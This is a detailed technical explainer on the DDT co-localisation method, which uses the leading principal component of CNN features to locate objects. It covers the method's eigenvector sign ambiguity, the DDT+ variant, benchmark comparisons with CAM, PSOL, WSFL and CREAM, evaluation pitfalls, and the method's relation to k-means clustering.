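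DDT, the algorithm published by Wei and colleagues, takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue but gives no rule for its sign. Zhang and Cao later released a program that uses DDT with VGG-16 to draw boxes on the ImageNet training photographs. Its instructions do not cover the sign either, although Chen-Lin Zhang was also a lead author of DDT. HaoMood's *DDT*, a Python version for image retrieval, also omits the sign from its description.

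In practice, the sign depends on the numerical library. HaoMood's version requires the Python library scikit-learn, whose principal component routine makes an entry with the largest absolute value positive so that repeated runs agree. This convention does not use any information about which cells show the object.

Several rules could work better. One uses the fact that VGG's activations are never negative. If every pair of channels had a positive covariance, the entries of the leading direction would all have the same sign, and it would be natural to make them positive. A high score would then mean a strong response in many channels, as in SCDA.

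But non-negative activations can still have negative covariances. Two channels that respond to different things, such as grass and birds, tend to be high in different cells. The leading direction can then have positive and negative entries. A more general rule is to choose the sign that makes the sum of the entries, $\mathbf{1}^\top\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$, positive. This rule has a simple interpretation:

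$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbf{1}^\top(\mathbf{x}_k-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\; p_k = \mathbf{1}^\top C\,\boldsymbol{\xi}_1 = \lambda_1\,\mathbf{1}^\top\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$$

The left-hand side is the covariance between a cell's channel sum and its DDT score. Since $\lambda_1$ is positive, a positive sum of entries means cells with high totals in SCDA's aggregation map tend to have high DDT scores. In the toy image, the rule gives (0, 1), which has the correct sign.

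The rule fails when the background produces the stronger response. Suppose half the cells are grass with the descriptor (6, 0) and half are object with (0, 5). All the variation then runs along (6, −5). These entries sum to a positive number, so the rule chooses this direction over (−6, 5) and gives the grass positive scores. Making the largest entry positive would give the same wrong answer.

TorchIO, a Python library for medical images, has a principal component routine with a different rule. By default it gives each component positive skewness, which means that the long tail of the distribution lies on the positive side. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the cells belongs to the object, all object cells share one score and all background cells share another. With the object on the positive side, the skewness is

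$$\frac{1-2f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}$$

The skewness is positive when the object covers less than half of the cells, so the rule puts the smaller group on the positive side. If the object covers 20% of the cells, the skewness is 1.5. In the toy image the object covers half of the cells, so the skewness is zero and the rule does not determine the sign. For objects that usually fill the frame, the rule would put the background on the positive side. The histograms of Wei and colleagues have few cells above zero and many near the lowest score, so the rule would give the sign they wanted.

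Each rule adds an assumption about objects that is not part of the eigenvector calculation, either that they cause a stronger total response or that they are smaller than their surroundings. A person could instead look at a few score maps and flip the direction if necessary. Each image set has only one sign, so the 20 classes of VOC would require 20 yes-or-no decisions. This is far less work than drawing a box in every image, but it is still a small amount of supervision.

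### Combining two layers: DDT+

Wei and colleagues designed DDT+ to get tighter boxes. They argue that deeper layers respond to whole concepts but lose visual detail, while earlier layers keep more detail but are less specific to one kind of object. DDT+ uses the last two convolutional layers of VGG-19.

The two layers go through the calculation separately, each with its own mean, covariance matrix and leading direction. From the last layer, DDT+ takes the largest connected region, as in DDT. From the preceding layer it takes all positive pixels, without selecting a region. The prediction is the intersection of the two:

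$$\hat{P}_{\text{last}} \cap \hat{P}_{\text{prev}}$$

In their example pictures, the map from the preceding layer follows the object's outline more closely but also covers objects of other kinds. The intersection removes most of these because the region from the last layer does not include them.

VGG-19 has no pooling step between these two layers, so their grids are the same size and cannot explain the finer outline. One possible explanation is that each cell in the last layer combines three by three cells from the layer before. Its descriptor therefore depends on a patch of the picture 32 pixels wider, so a cell just outside the object is more likely to respond to the object.

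| Test set | DDT | DDT+ | Change in CorLoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 46.9 | 48.5 | +1.6 |
| VOC 2012 | 49.4 | 51.1 | +1.7 |
| Six ImageNet categories outside the training set | 69.1 | 70.4 | +1.3 |
| Object Discovery | 88.13 | 87.39 | −0.74 |

The gain on the first three averages about 1.5 points. The loss on Object Discovery amounts to two pictures, one of a car and one of a horse, so it is weak evidence that DDT+ does worse there.

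Intersecting can only remove pixels, so a DDT+ box is never larger than the DDT box for the same picture. Intersecting should help where DDT's region spreads beyond the object and hurt where the region is already too small. The results by class are consistent with this. On VOC 2007, CorLoc rose in 12 classes, including sheep (35.3 to 39.7), cars (57.0 to 61.3) and aeroplanes (67.3 to 71.4). It stayed the same in seven classes and fell only for potted plants, from 15.0 to 12.2. Among the six ImageNet categories, it fell only for rakes, from 30.3 to 28.3. Plants and rakes both have thin parts that a stricter selection could easily cut off.

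Wei and colleagues report that the regions improve most visibly for bottles. But CorLoc for bottles on VOC 2007 is 8.5 with both methods, and on VOC 2012 it rises only from 13.0 to 14.2. A region can fit its object better without its box passing the 0.5 overlap threshold, and most of the bottle boxes are evidently still far below it.

DDT+ also makes the sign problem harder because each layer has its own eigenvector. If one of the two signs is wrong, DDT+ intersects the object region from one layer with the background region from the other, leaving little or nothing.

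### Computing cost

Wei and colleagues timed DDT on the 171 aeroplane pictures of VOC 2007. The principal component calculation took 5.7 seconds for all 120,941 descriptors. Running the network took longer, about 31 seconds for the set on a graphics processor (0.18 seconds per picture) and about two and a half minutes on an ordinary processor (0.86 seconds per picture). The principal component calculation was therefore roughly a sixth of the total time with a graphics processor and about 4% without one.

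The transform for DDT+ took 11.9 seconds, about twice as long as for DDT, because it processes two sets of descriptors. Running the network took no longer, since a single pass produces the output of both layers.

Building the covariance matrix takes about 260,000 multiplications per descriptor, so this computation grows in proportion to the number of images. Calculating the eigenvectors takes the same amount of computation for any number of images, and DDT needs only one of the 512.

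Memory can matter more than time for large sets. The mean and covariance require only running totals, because

$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbf{x}_k\mathbf{x}_k^\top - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\bar{\mathbf{x}}^\top$$

so a program can discard each picture's descriptors after adding them in. But it cannot score any cell until it has processed every picture, because the direction depends on them all. It must either store the descriptors, which take about 250 megabytes for the aeroplanes at four bytes per number, or run the network a second time. SCDA has no such requirement, since it finishes one picture before starting the next.

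### What the box loses

A box summarizes a score map only roughly, and drawing one introduces several kinds of error even when the leading direction separates the object well.

The coarse grid matters most for small objects. Suppose an object measures 48 by 48 pixels and fills three by three cells, and the positive region extends one cell too far on every side. The box then covers five by five cells, so its IoU is 9/25, or 0.36, which counts as a failure. The same error around an object of ten by ten cells gives an IoU of 100/144, or 0.69, which counts as correct. An error of one cell is plausible because each descriptor also depends on pixels outside its own patch.

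DDT loses information in two ways when an image contains several objects of the same kind. If the objects are apart, it boxes only the one with the largest region, which CorLoc does not penalise. If they touch, they form one region and get one box. When two equal objects side by side fill that box, its IoU with each is exactly 0.5. CorLoc requires more than 0.5, so the box counts as wrong even if the score map is perfect.

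Thin parts cause errors out of proportion to their area, because the extreme points of a region determine the box. A cell that contains a rake's handle also contains a lot of lawn, so its score may fall below zero. If the rake lies diagonally across the picture and the region covers only two thirds of its length, the box has two thirds of the correct width and height. Its IoU is 4/9, or 0.44, even though DDT found most of the rake. A thin strip of background connected to the object can also stretch the box far beyond it.

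The threshold also discards the size of the scores, so a cell barely above zero counts as much as the highest-scoring one. Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rescaling the scores and treating them as probabilities in a conditional random field, a model that labels each pixel and favours the same label for neighbouring pixels that look alike. This could produce an outline that follows edges in the photograph instead of cell borders, and would turn DDT into a co-segmentation method.

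Another remedy is to train on the boxes despite their errors. In *Rethinking the Route Towards Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Zhang, Cao and Wu (2020) treated automatically generated boxes as noisy annotations and trained a network to predict box coordinates from the picture, without using class labels. This method is called PSOL, and Zhang and Cao's program produces the DDT boxes for it. Because the network predicts coordinates directly, its boxes do not have to follow the cell grid. Errors that vary from picture to picture can also partly cancel during training, but the network would probably reproduce a systematic error, such as always cutting off the legs of a chair.

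### Using the scores as weights

Image retrieval does not need a box, so it can use the scores without a threshold. HaoMood's version of DDT retrieves photographs of landmarks from two collections, one of 5,063 pictures from Oxford and one of 6,392 from Paris, with 55 queries for each. It computes one leading direction from all the descriptors in a collection and skips the largest-region step. Each picture's vector is the sum of its descriptors, weighted by their scores:

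$$\mathbf{f} = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_{ij}$$

Cells with high scores therefore contribute most, and cells with scores near zero contribute almost nothing. SCDA's selection instead gives each cell a weight of 1 or 0.

Negative scores can cancel part of the object's response. In the toy image, the ten object cells add 10 × 2.5 × (3, 5) = (75, 125). The sky adds nothing because its descriptor is zero, and the grass adds 5 × (−2.5) × (6, 0) = (−75, 0). The total is (0, 125), so the grass has cancelled the object's response in channel 1, even though that response is part of the object's appearance. Setting the negative scores to zero first would give (75, 125), which points in the same direction as the object's descriptor.

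The cancellation does not depend on these particular numbers. Since the scores average zero over the pool, the average of $p_k\mathbf{x}_k$ over all cells is $C\boldsymbol{\xi}_1 = \lambda_1\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$. If negative weights stay in the sum, the vectors of the different pictures all share a component along the leading direction. This component does not help to tell one landmark from another, because the pictures differ in how their vectors deviate from it.

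HaoMood's program then whitens the vectors, which normally starts with subtracting a mean and so removes much of a shared component. It learns the whitening from the Paris images when testing on Oxford, and vice versa. HaoMood's description includes no retrieval scores, so it doesn't show whether soft weights work better than selecting cells with a threshold.

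## How accurate the boxes are

In 2017, Wei and colleagues reported that DDT was more accurate than any earlier co-localisation method they compared it with. Methods that use self-supervised transformers have since achieved higher accuracy, but the 2017 results still show which objects a single direction can and cannot locate.

### The 2017 results

| Method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | Object Discovery |
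|---|---|---|---|
| SCDA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 83.20 |
| Cho and colleagues | 36.6 | 41.8 | 84.19 |
| Li and colleagues | 40.0 | 43.8 | not reported |
| DDT | 46.9 | 49.4 | 88.13 |
| DDT+ | 48.5 | 51.1 | 87.39 |

All figures are CorLoc, averaged over classes, and the VOC figures leave out pictures that contain only difficult or truncated objects.

Wei and colleagues ran both SCDA and DDT with VGG-19, so the network does not explain the 17-point gap between the two methods on VOC 2007. They also reran Li and colleagues' method with VGG-19 features, which raised its scores to 41.9 on VOC 2007 and 45.6 on VOC 2012 and reduced DDT's lead to 5.0 and 3.8 points.

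DDT computes the leading direction from the same images on which it is scored. The calculation uses no ground-truth boxes, but the results don't show how well a direction works on new images of the same class.

Object Discovery is small enough that its percentages can be converted into counts. Of the 264 pictures that show the object, DDT boxed 232 correctly, the method of Cho and colleagues 222, and SCDA 219. Airplane pictures account for seven of DDT's ten-picture lead over the method of Cho and colleagues. SCDA does well here because it assumes that each picture contains only one object, which is true of these pictures.

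Villa-Vásquez and Pedersoli found that some papers give the size of the VOC 2007 test set as 3,550 images and others as 4,548, although both groups describe the same selection. The larger figure may count an image once for each class it contains.

### Results by class

Scores vary very widely between classes, which the averages don't show. The table below lists the VOC 2007 classes in order of DDT's score. The last column gives the scores for the strongest weakly supervised method in the comparison, which Wang and colleagues published in 2014.

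| Class | SCDA | Li and colleagues | DDT | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 48.0 | 45.0 | 80.5 | 43.5 |
| Train | 46.4 | 65.2 | 75.0 | 49.1 |
| Horse | 51.5 | 69.4 | 73.8 | 58.3 |
| Dog | 49.8 | 47.3 | 72.6 | 56.7 |
| Motorbike | 49.7 | 66.8 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Aeroplane | 54.4 | 73.1 | 67.3 | 80.1 |
| Bus | 39.3 | 53.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 |
| Bicycle | 27.2 | 45.0 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Bird | 43.4 | 43.4 | 61.3 | 51.5 |
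| Car | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 74.2 |
| Sofa | 22.6 | 25.5 | 54.7 | 47.2 |
| Cow | 32.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.4 |
| Sheep | 22.1 | 51.5 | 35.3 | 58.8 |
| TV | 6.1 | 16.8 | 29.4 | 60.9 |
| Boat | 13.5 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| Dining table | 16.3 | 14.3 | 22.5 | 16.3 |
| Potted plant | 6.1 | 12.8 | 15.0 | 38.3 |
| Chair | 6.2 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 26.2 |
| Bottle | 2.8 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 21.0 |
| Person | 7.7 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 14.1 |
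| Mean | 29.5 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 47.7 |

Only cows score within seven points of DDT's average. DDT boxes four cats out of five correctly but only about one person in fourteen.

DDT beats SCDA in every class except person, and the same holds on VOC 2012. Cats, sofas and dogs account for about two thirds of DDT's lead over Li and colleagues' method, and DDT does worse than that method on aeroplanes, boats, cars, sheep and people.

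The low score on people also affects the published average less than the number of images with people would suggest. People appear in 1,023 images, more than a fifth of the larger total of 4,548, but the class makes up only a twentieth of the average. DDT leads Li and colleagues by about 8 points on average over the other 19 classes and trails by 17 on people. If the 8-point lead held for all the other images, DDT would lead by only about 2.5 points in an average over images, compared with 6.9 in the published average.

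Wei and colleagues' claim that DDT works well on small objects such as bottles and chairs is true only in comparison with other co-localisation methods. On VOC 2007, only 8.5% of its boxes for bottles and 9.4% of its boxes for chairs are correct, compared with 6.8% and 8.6% for the best earlier methods. On VOC 2012, it made a clear gain on bottles, from 7.4% to 13.0%, but almost none on chairs, from 18.2% to 18.4%.

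Small size cannot be the only difficulty. Dining tables are rarely small, yet DDT finds fewer than a quarter of them, perhaps because chairs, plates and people hide much of the table.

### Weakly supervised methods of the time

Wei and colleagues also compared DDT on VOC 2007 with seven weakly supervised methods, all of which use negative images. Six scored between 30.4 and 43.9, below DDT's 46.9. The seventh, by Wang and colleagues, scored 47.7, between DDT and DDT+.

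DDT+'s lead of 0.8 points is too small to establish a ranking. Eleven more correct boxes in the sheep class would change the mean across classes by as much, if that class has 68 pictures. The published percentages for sheep fit 68 pictures, not the 49 that Cho and colleagues counted.

The two methods also succeed on different objects. Wang and colleagues' method scores higher than DDT in 11 of the 20 classes, with twice its score on televisions and more than twice its score on bottles, chairs and plants. DDT scores much higher on cats and trains. Ren and colleagues' 2016 method, which is also weakly supervised, did better than DDT on people, finding 41.2% of them, but worse on cats, finding 48.6%. DDT can therefore match the average score of methods that have negative images, but it doesn't replace them for every kind of object.

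### A larger test with four networks

VOC has only 20 classes, and Wei and colleagues used a single network. In the paper that introduced PSOL, Zhang and colleagues tested DDT with four networks on the thousand classes of ImageNet and the 200 bird species of CUB-200. They wanted a method that could draw boxes on unlabelled training pictures accurately enough to train another network.

The researchers resized the training pictures to 448 by 448 pixels and computed a leading direction for each class, using an average of about 1,280 pictures per class on ImageNet and 30 on CUB-200. They then applied these directions to separate test pictures, 50,000 from ImageNet and 5,794 from CUB-200, so this test shows how well a direction works on new pictures. For each test picture, the program received the correct class and used that class's direction.

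GT-Known accuracy is the percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 when the program is given the correct class. It is nearly the same as CorLoc.

The main rival was class activation mapping (CAM), which also gives each cell a weighted sum of its channels:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k\, x_{ij,k}$$

CAM takes the weights $w_k$ from the last layer of a classifier, which has a separate list of weights for each class. A cell with a high value raises the score of that class. DDT takes the weights from the leading direction, so they depend on how the descriptors vary and not directly on what separates the classes. ACoL and SPG extend CAM to try to cover more of the object.

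| Method | Network | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | VGG-16 | 59.00 | 57.96 |
| ACoL | VGG-16 | 62.96 | 59.30 |
| SPG | Inception-V3 | 64.69 | 60.50 |
| DDT | VGG-16 | 61.41 | 84.55 |
| DDT | ResNet-50 | 59.92 | 72.39 |
| DDT | DenseNet-161 | 61.92 | 78.09 |
| DDT | Inception-V3 | 51.87 | 51.80 |

On ImageNet, DDT is slightly better than CAM with the same network and slightly worse than the two extensions. On birds, it is 24 points better than the best of them. A classifier trained to tell similar species apart tends to rely on a distinctive part, such as the head, whereas all the bird's parts can contribute to the variation that DDT uses.

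The choice of network changes accuracy by 10 points on ImageNet and 33 on CUB-200. DDT with Inception-V3 is less accurate than CAM on both collections. On CUB-200's bird images, DDT and SCDA each lose about 12 points when ResNet-50 replaces VGG-16.

Zhang and colleagues chose VGG-16 to draw the training boxes. DenseNet-161 was half a point more accurate on ImageNet, but it was slower, and it was less accurate on birds. They compared the networks' accuracy on the validation and test pictures because many ImageNet training pictures have no true boxes. DDT uses no boxes, but its 84.55 on CUB-200 is the best of four results, selected with the help of true boxes. Someone with unannotated pictures couldn't make that comparison, and would get 51.80 if they chose Inception-V3.

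### Training a network on the boxes

For PSOL, Zhang and colleagues replaced the last layer of a classification network with two fully connected layers that output the coordinates of the box's corner, its width and its height, each as a fraction of the picture's size. They trained the network to minimise the squared difference between these values and those of the DDT box. They kept the learning rate constant, following earlier findings that high learning rates work better with noisy labels.

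With VGG-16, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.41 to 64.03, and DenseNet-161 reached 66.28 after learning from the same VGG-16 boxes. More than a third of DDT's boxes on the test pictures were wrong, and the training boxes were presumably no better, so some of the errors evidently cancelled out over the 1.28 million training pictures.

The results on birds are more mixed. DenseNet-161 reached 92.54, but a variant of VGG-16 with fewer layers reached only 80.45, less than DDT without training. In Zhang and colleagues' own table, four of their ten models score below DDT on the stricter measure that also requires the predicted species to be correct, although they claim that all their models far outperform previous methods on CUB-200, including DDT.

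*Weakly Supervised Foreground Learning for Weakly Supervised Localization and Detection* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2021) uses the DDT boxes to train a network. Its method, WSFL, turns each box into a coarse grid, typically 14 by 14 cells, with 1 in the cells inside the box and 0 in the others. The network learns to predict this grid from the image, and a threshold on its output gives the final box.

| Training target | Network | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
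|---|---|---|---|
| None (DDT itself) | VGG-16 | 61.41 | 84.55 |
| Coordinates of DDT boxes (PSOL) | VGG-16 variant | 63.72 | 80.45 |
| Grids from DDT boxes (WSFL) | VGG-16 variant | 66.95 | 92.92 |
| Grids from DDT boxes (WSFL) | ResNet-50 | 69.53 | 94.75 |
| Grids from true annotations | ResNet-50 | 72.80 | 98.45 |

Both methods use the same variant of VGG-16, so most of the 12-point difference on birds probably comes from predicting a grid instead of four coordinates. A grid gives the network about 200 yes-or-no examples per picture, and every cell outside a box helps it learn what background looks like. WSFL had also trained on ImageNet boxes first, and without that step it reached 91.18.

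The last two rows of the table show how much DDT's errors affect the trained network. Replacing DDT's boxes with true annotations improved it by only 3 to 4 points, so the boxes are much more useful for training than their accuracy suggests. This result applies to ImageNet and CUB-200, where most pictures have one obvious subject. When Zhang, Li and Wu applied a network trained on ImageNet to VOC, it worked poorly on people and plants, and they stopped using its output for those two classes.

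### Whether localisation depends on the class

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the PSOL experiments that localisation should be class-agnostic, meaning that a method should locate an object without classifying it.

Training one network to predict both the class and the box gave lower accuracy than training two separate networks. On ImageNet, the difference was between 0.9 and 2.4 points across the five networks tested. This is consistent with the idea that a classifier benefits from focusing on a distinctive part of the object, while a localiser has to find all of it.

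A box network trained on ImageNet also worked on the bird dataset CUB-200 without further training. DenseNet-161 scored 92.07 this way, almost the same as after training on CUB-200. The VGG-16 variant scored higher after training on ImageNet (89.11) than after training on CUB-200 (80.45), probably because it was trained on 200 times as many pictures. This is good evidence that such a network can find objects without a label for them, but weaker evidence that it can find unfamiliar objects, because ImageNet already includes dozens of kinds of bird.

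Their argument from DDT's own accuracy is less convincing, because DDT relies on class labels even though it doesn't use the classifier's weights. They computed a separate direction for each class, which required labels to sort the training pictures, and used the correct label again to choose the direction for each test picture. Yet they call DDT class-agnostic and take its success on birds as a sign that localisation doesn't need class labels.

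Once trained, the box network needs no label, so "class-agnostic" is accurate. The paper has no experiment that computes one direction for all 200 bird species, which would have tested whether DDT needs the labels.

### Missing wings and tails

In *CREAM*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022) proposed another way to draw training boxes and compared it with DDT. During classification training, their method keeps two average descriptors for each class, one for cells where CAM gives a high value and one for the rest. For a new picture, it compares each cell's descriptor with the two averages to estimate the probability that the cell belongs to the object, then adjusts the averages to fit that picture. After two rounds, it adds the resulting map to the CAM map.

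The method's clustering does not determine which of the two groups is the object, which is the same ambiguity as DDT's sign. Xu and colleagues choose the group with the higher average probability over the region that CAM marks.

| Network | DDT, ImageNet | CREAM, ImageNet | DDT, CUB-200 | CREAM, CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 61.4 | 68.0 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Inception-V3 | 51.9 | 70.8 | 51.8 | 72.8 |
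| ResNet-50 | 59.9 | 69.1 | 72.4 | 88.0 |

CREAM is better throughout, but on birds its lead with VGG-16 is only 2 points, compared with 16 for ResNet-50 and 21 for Inception-V3. CREAM also has an advantage because its network trains on the class labels of each collection, while DDT uses the network as it is. The DDT figures match those in the PSOL paper after rounding, so Xu and colleagues probably took them from there.

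The example pictures show that DDT often misses part of a bird with long wings or a long tail. Both methods also have difficulty with reflections, such as that of a bird on water.

A predicted box can leave out part of the object without lowering the published accuracy. If the predicted box lies entirely inside the true one, its IoU is the fraction of the true box that it covers. A box that leaves out a bird's tail, and with it 40% of the true box's area, still has an IoU of 0.6 and counts as correct. Many of the birds counted as correct in DDT's score of 84.55 on CUB-200 therefore probably have a wing or tail outside the predicted box.

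### Thresholds and model selection

Most weakly supervised methods produce a map with values between 0 and 1, and the box depends on where they cut it off. Many papers used a threshold of 0.2, and *MinMaxCAM* (2021) lists six of them. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues argued that a fixed threshold is misleading because the best value depends on the data and the network. They proposed trying all thresholds $\tau$ and reporting the highest accuracy:

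$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{IoU}\big(\text{box}(s_n, \tau),\, B_n\big) \ge \delta\right]$$

Here $s_n$ is the map for picture $n$, $B_n$ is the true box, and $\delta$ is the required overlap, usually 0.5. When each method used its best threshold, the methods published after CAM were no better than CAM, so much of their reported progress had come from the choice of threshold.

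DDT always uses a threshold of zero, whereas MaxBoxAcc reports accuracy at the best threshold. A search over thresholds could raise DDT's accuracy but not lower it, so comparing its published figures with a later method's MaxBoxAcc may put DDT at a disadvantage.

Finding the best threshold and deciding when to stop training both require true boxes. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, measured how much eight methods depend on them. CAM scored 70.40 on CUB-200 when the model was chosen using true boxes, but only about 30 when it was chosen by classification accuracy. On ImageNet its score fell from 64 to about 46. Localisation accuracy peaks early in training and then declines while classification is still improving, so the model that classifies best usually localises poorly.

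DDT also avoids this problem, because it involves no training after the network is downloaded. The user still has to choose the network, the layer and the picture size, and the choice of network alone can change accuracy on birds by 33 points.

Murtaza and colleagues found that approximate boxes are good enough for choosing a model. They drew boxes automatically on the validation pictures, using either CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, or a region proposal network trained on hand-drawn boxes. When they used these boxes to choose both the model and the threshold, CAM scored 67.98 and 68.93 on CUB-200, close to the 69.20 with true boxes. Boxes from Selective Search, an older method that involves no training, were much less accurate, and using them gave a score of 22.79. DDT's boxes might also work, at least with VGG-16, but Murtaza and colleagues did not include them.

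Another option is to draw some boxes by hand. Choe and colleagues trained a network on true annotations for only a few pictures per class, and it outperformed the weakly supervised methods of the time. With ResNet-50, it reached 95.80 on CUB-200 and 67.5 on ImageNet. They concluded that weakly supervised localisation is ill-posed, because image labels alone do not determine which pixels belong to the object.

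Zhang, Li and Wu replied that WSFL reaches similar accuracy (94.75 and 69.53) without any true boxes, and that none of its steps use the test set. The steps themselves don't, but Zhang, Li and Wu chose DDT as the source of their boxes because of the PSOL results, and PSOL selected DDT by comparing methods on test images.

Even with careful model selection, a single overlap threshold can rank methods misleadingly. On ImageNet, Murtaza and colleagues measured 64.06 for CAM and 63.77 for HaS, a method that hides random parts of each training picture, at one threshold. But the average IoU of the boxes was higher for HaS (58.49) than for CAM (57.89). Differences of a point or two in CorLoc, such as those between DDT and DDT+, therefore don't establish which method's boxes fit better overall.

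### Comparison with a box in the centre

Photographers tend to place their subject near the middle of the picture, so a box in the centre is often correct without any analysis of the image. If such a box is correct 55% of the time, a method with 60% accuracy improves on it by only five percentage points.

Xu and colleagues include a centre baseline of this kind, but measure it with MaxBoxAccV2. The journal paper *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) describes this measure as the average of the accuracies at overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The centre baseline scores 54.4 on CUB-200 and 48.9 on ImageNet, while CAM averages 61.1 and 62.4 over three networks. On the bird images of CUB-200, CAM is therefore only about 7 points better than a baseline that ignores the picture.

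These averages do not give the baseline's accuracy at 0.5, but they limit it. Let $a_{0.3}$, $a_{0.5}$ and $a_{0.7}$ be its accuracy at the three overlaps. On CUB-200 they add up to 3 × 54.4 = 163.2. A looser requirement can only raise accuracy, so $a_{0.3}$ is at least as large as $a_{0.5}$, and

$$2\,a_{0.5} \le a_{0.3} + a_{0.5} \le 163.2$$

A box in the centre of the image scores at most 81.6 on CUB-200, so DDT with VGG-16, at 84.55, is certainly better. The centre box's actual score is probably much lower than 81.6. If its accuracy falls evenly as the overlap threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.7, it would score 54.4, and DDT with Inception-V3, at 51.80, would be no better.

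On ImageNet the same calculation gives a limit of 73.35, which is higher than any of DDT's scores there, so it doesn't settle the question. If the fall were even, the centre box would score 48.9, about 12 points below DDT with VGG-16 but only 3 points below DDT with Inception-V3.

Wei and colleagues give no centre baseline for VOC. The closest comparison is the 19.8 that Li and colleagues obtained on VOC 2007 by choosing the candidate box with the highest objectness in each picture. DDT averages 46.9, well above that, but it scores below 19.8 for people, bottles, chairs and plants.

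## Why the leading direction can separate object from background

The leading direction depends on how the descriptors differ. If a channel had the value 7 in every cell of every aeroplane photograph, all the images would share that feature, but its variance and its weight in $\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$ would both be zero. The explanation by Wei and colleagues that positive DDT scores mark what the images have in common is therefore incomplete.

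A contrast that recurs in many images contributes more variance, so how common an object is matters indirectly. Suppose a hundred photographs each contain an aeroplane that covers a fifth of the cells, and ten of them also contain a person who covers a fifth. Aeroplane cells then make up 20% of the pool and person cells 2%. If both differ equally strongly from the background, the aeroplanes contribute about eight times as much variance. But contrasts within the background can also recur. If most of the photographs show sky above tarmac, that contrast may contribute more variance than the aeroplanes do.

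### Two groups of cells

Suppose every cell in the pool belongs to either the object or the background, and let $p$ be the fraction that belongs to the object. Earlier formulas used $p$ for a cell's score, which is written $s$ from here on. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_o$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_b$ be the mean descriptors of the object and background cells, and let $D = \boldsymbol{\mu}_o - \boldsymbol{\mu}_b$.

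The mean of the whole pool is $\bar{\mathbf{x}} = p\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_o + (1-p)\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_b$. The object mean therefore differs from it by $(1-p)D$, and the background mean by $-pD$. Weighting each group by its share gives the covariance that comes from the difference between the groups:

$$p\,(1-p)^2\,DD^\top + (1-p)\,p^2\,DD^\top = p(1-p)\,DD^\top$$

The rest of the covariance comes from variation inside the groups. If $\Sigma_o$ and $\Sigma_b$ are the covariance matrices of the object cells and the background cells, the total is

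$$C = W + p(1-p)\,DD^\top, \qquad W = p\,\Sigma_o + (1-p)\,\Sigma_b$$

The between-group term adds variance $p(1-p)\lVert D\rVert^2$ along $D$ and none in any perpendicular direction. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the object fills half the cells, 0.16 when it fills a fifth, and about 0.05 when it fills a twentieth.

If the variation inside the groups were equally large in every direction, the leading direction would be exactly $D$, however small the object. Real features rarely vary so evenly. In general, the leading direction follows $D$ only when the between-group term dominates. When it doesn't, the eigenvector equation shows how the direction tilts. Unless $\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$ is perpendicular to $D$, it is proportional to

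$$(\lambda_1 I - W)^{-1} D$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Along an axis where the variance inside the groups is $w$, this formula divides the component of $D$ by $\lambda_1 - w$. The closer $w$ comes to $\lambda_1$, the smaller the divisor, so the leading direction tilts towards axes with a lot of variation inside the groups. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method for separating two labelled groups, does the opposite. It uses $W^{-1}D$, which reduces the weight of those axes. DDT cannot use this correction because it has no labels from which to estimate $W$.

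### Two-cluster k-means and the zero threshold

Wei and colleagues call zero a natural threshold, and a result about k-means clustering gives a more specific reason for using it. With two clusters, k-means splits a list of vectors to minimise the variance inside the groups, which is the average squared distance from each vector to the mean of its own group. Since the total variance is fixed, this is the same as maximising $p(1-p)\lVert D\rVert^2$ over all possible splits, where $p$ and $D$ now describe the two groups a split produces.

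There are far too many splits to try them all. The alternative is to describe a split by one number per cell, $q_k$, equal to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ in the group with share $p$ and to $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ in the other group. These numbers have a mean of zero and a mean square of one, and the between-group variance is

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_k q_k\,\mathbf{x}_k \Big\rVert^2$$

The problem becomes easy if we relax it, letting $q_k$ take any value as long as the mean stays zero and the mean square stays one. Zha, He and colleagues had shown that an eigenvector calculation solves a relaxed form of k-means. Ding and He (2004), in *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis*, then proved that the principal components are the continuous solutions. For two clusters, the best relaxed $q_k$ is the score $s_k$ divided by $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$. The exact $q_k$ is positive in one group and negative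 in the other, so an obvious way to get two groups from the relaxed solution is to split the cells by the sign of their scores.

Ding and He also derived a lower bound on the k-means objective. For two clusters, this bound is the total variance minus $\lambda_1$. In the original toy image, where the object fills half of the cells, the total variance is 10.75 and $\lambda_1$ is 6.25, so no split can have a value below 4.5. Separating the object from the background gives exactly 4.5, so it is the best possible split.

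The sign of the score does not always give the best split. Zero is the mean of all the scores, so it lies closer to the mean of the larger group, whereas k-means places the border halfway between the two group means. Suppose the object covers 10% of the cells and its mean score is 10 units above the background's, so that the background mean is −1 and the object mean is +9. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of the background cells score above zero. These background cells outnumber the object cells almost three to one. A threshold of 4, halfway between the means, would misclassify fewer than 1% of the cells in either group.

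A threshold at zero can therefore select too much background when the object is small, even if the leading direction is exactly right. How much it selects depends on how widely the background scores spread. They appear less spread out in the histograms of Wei and colleagues than in this example.

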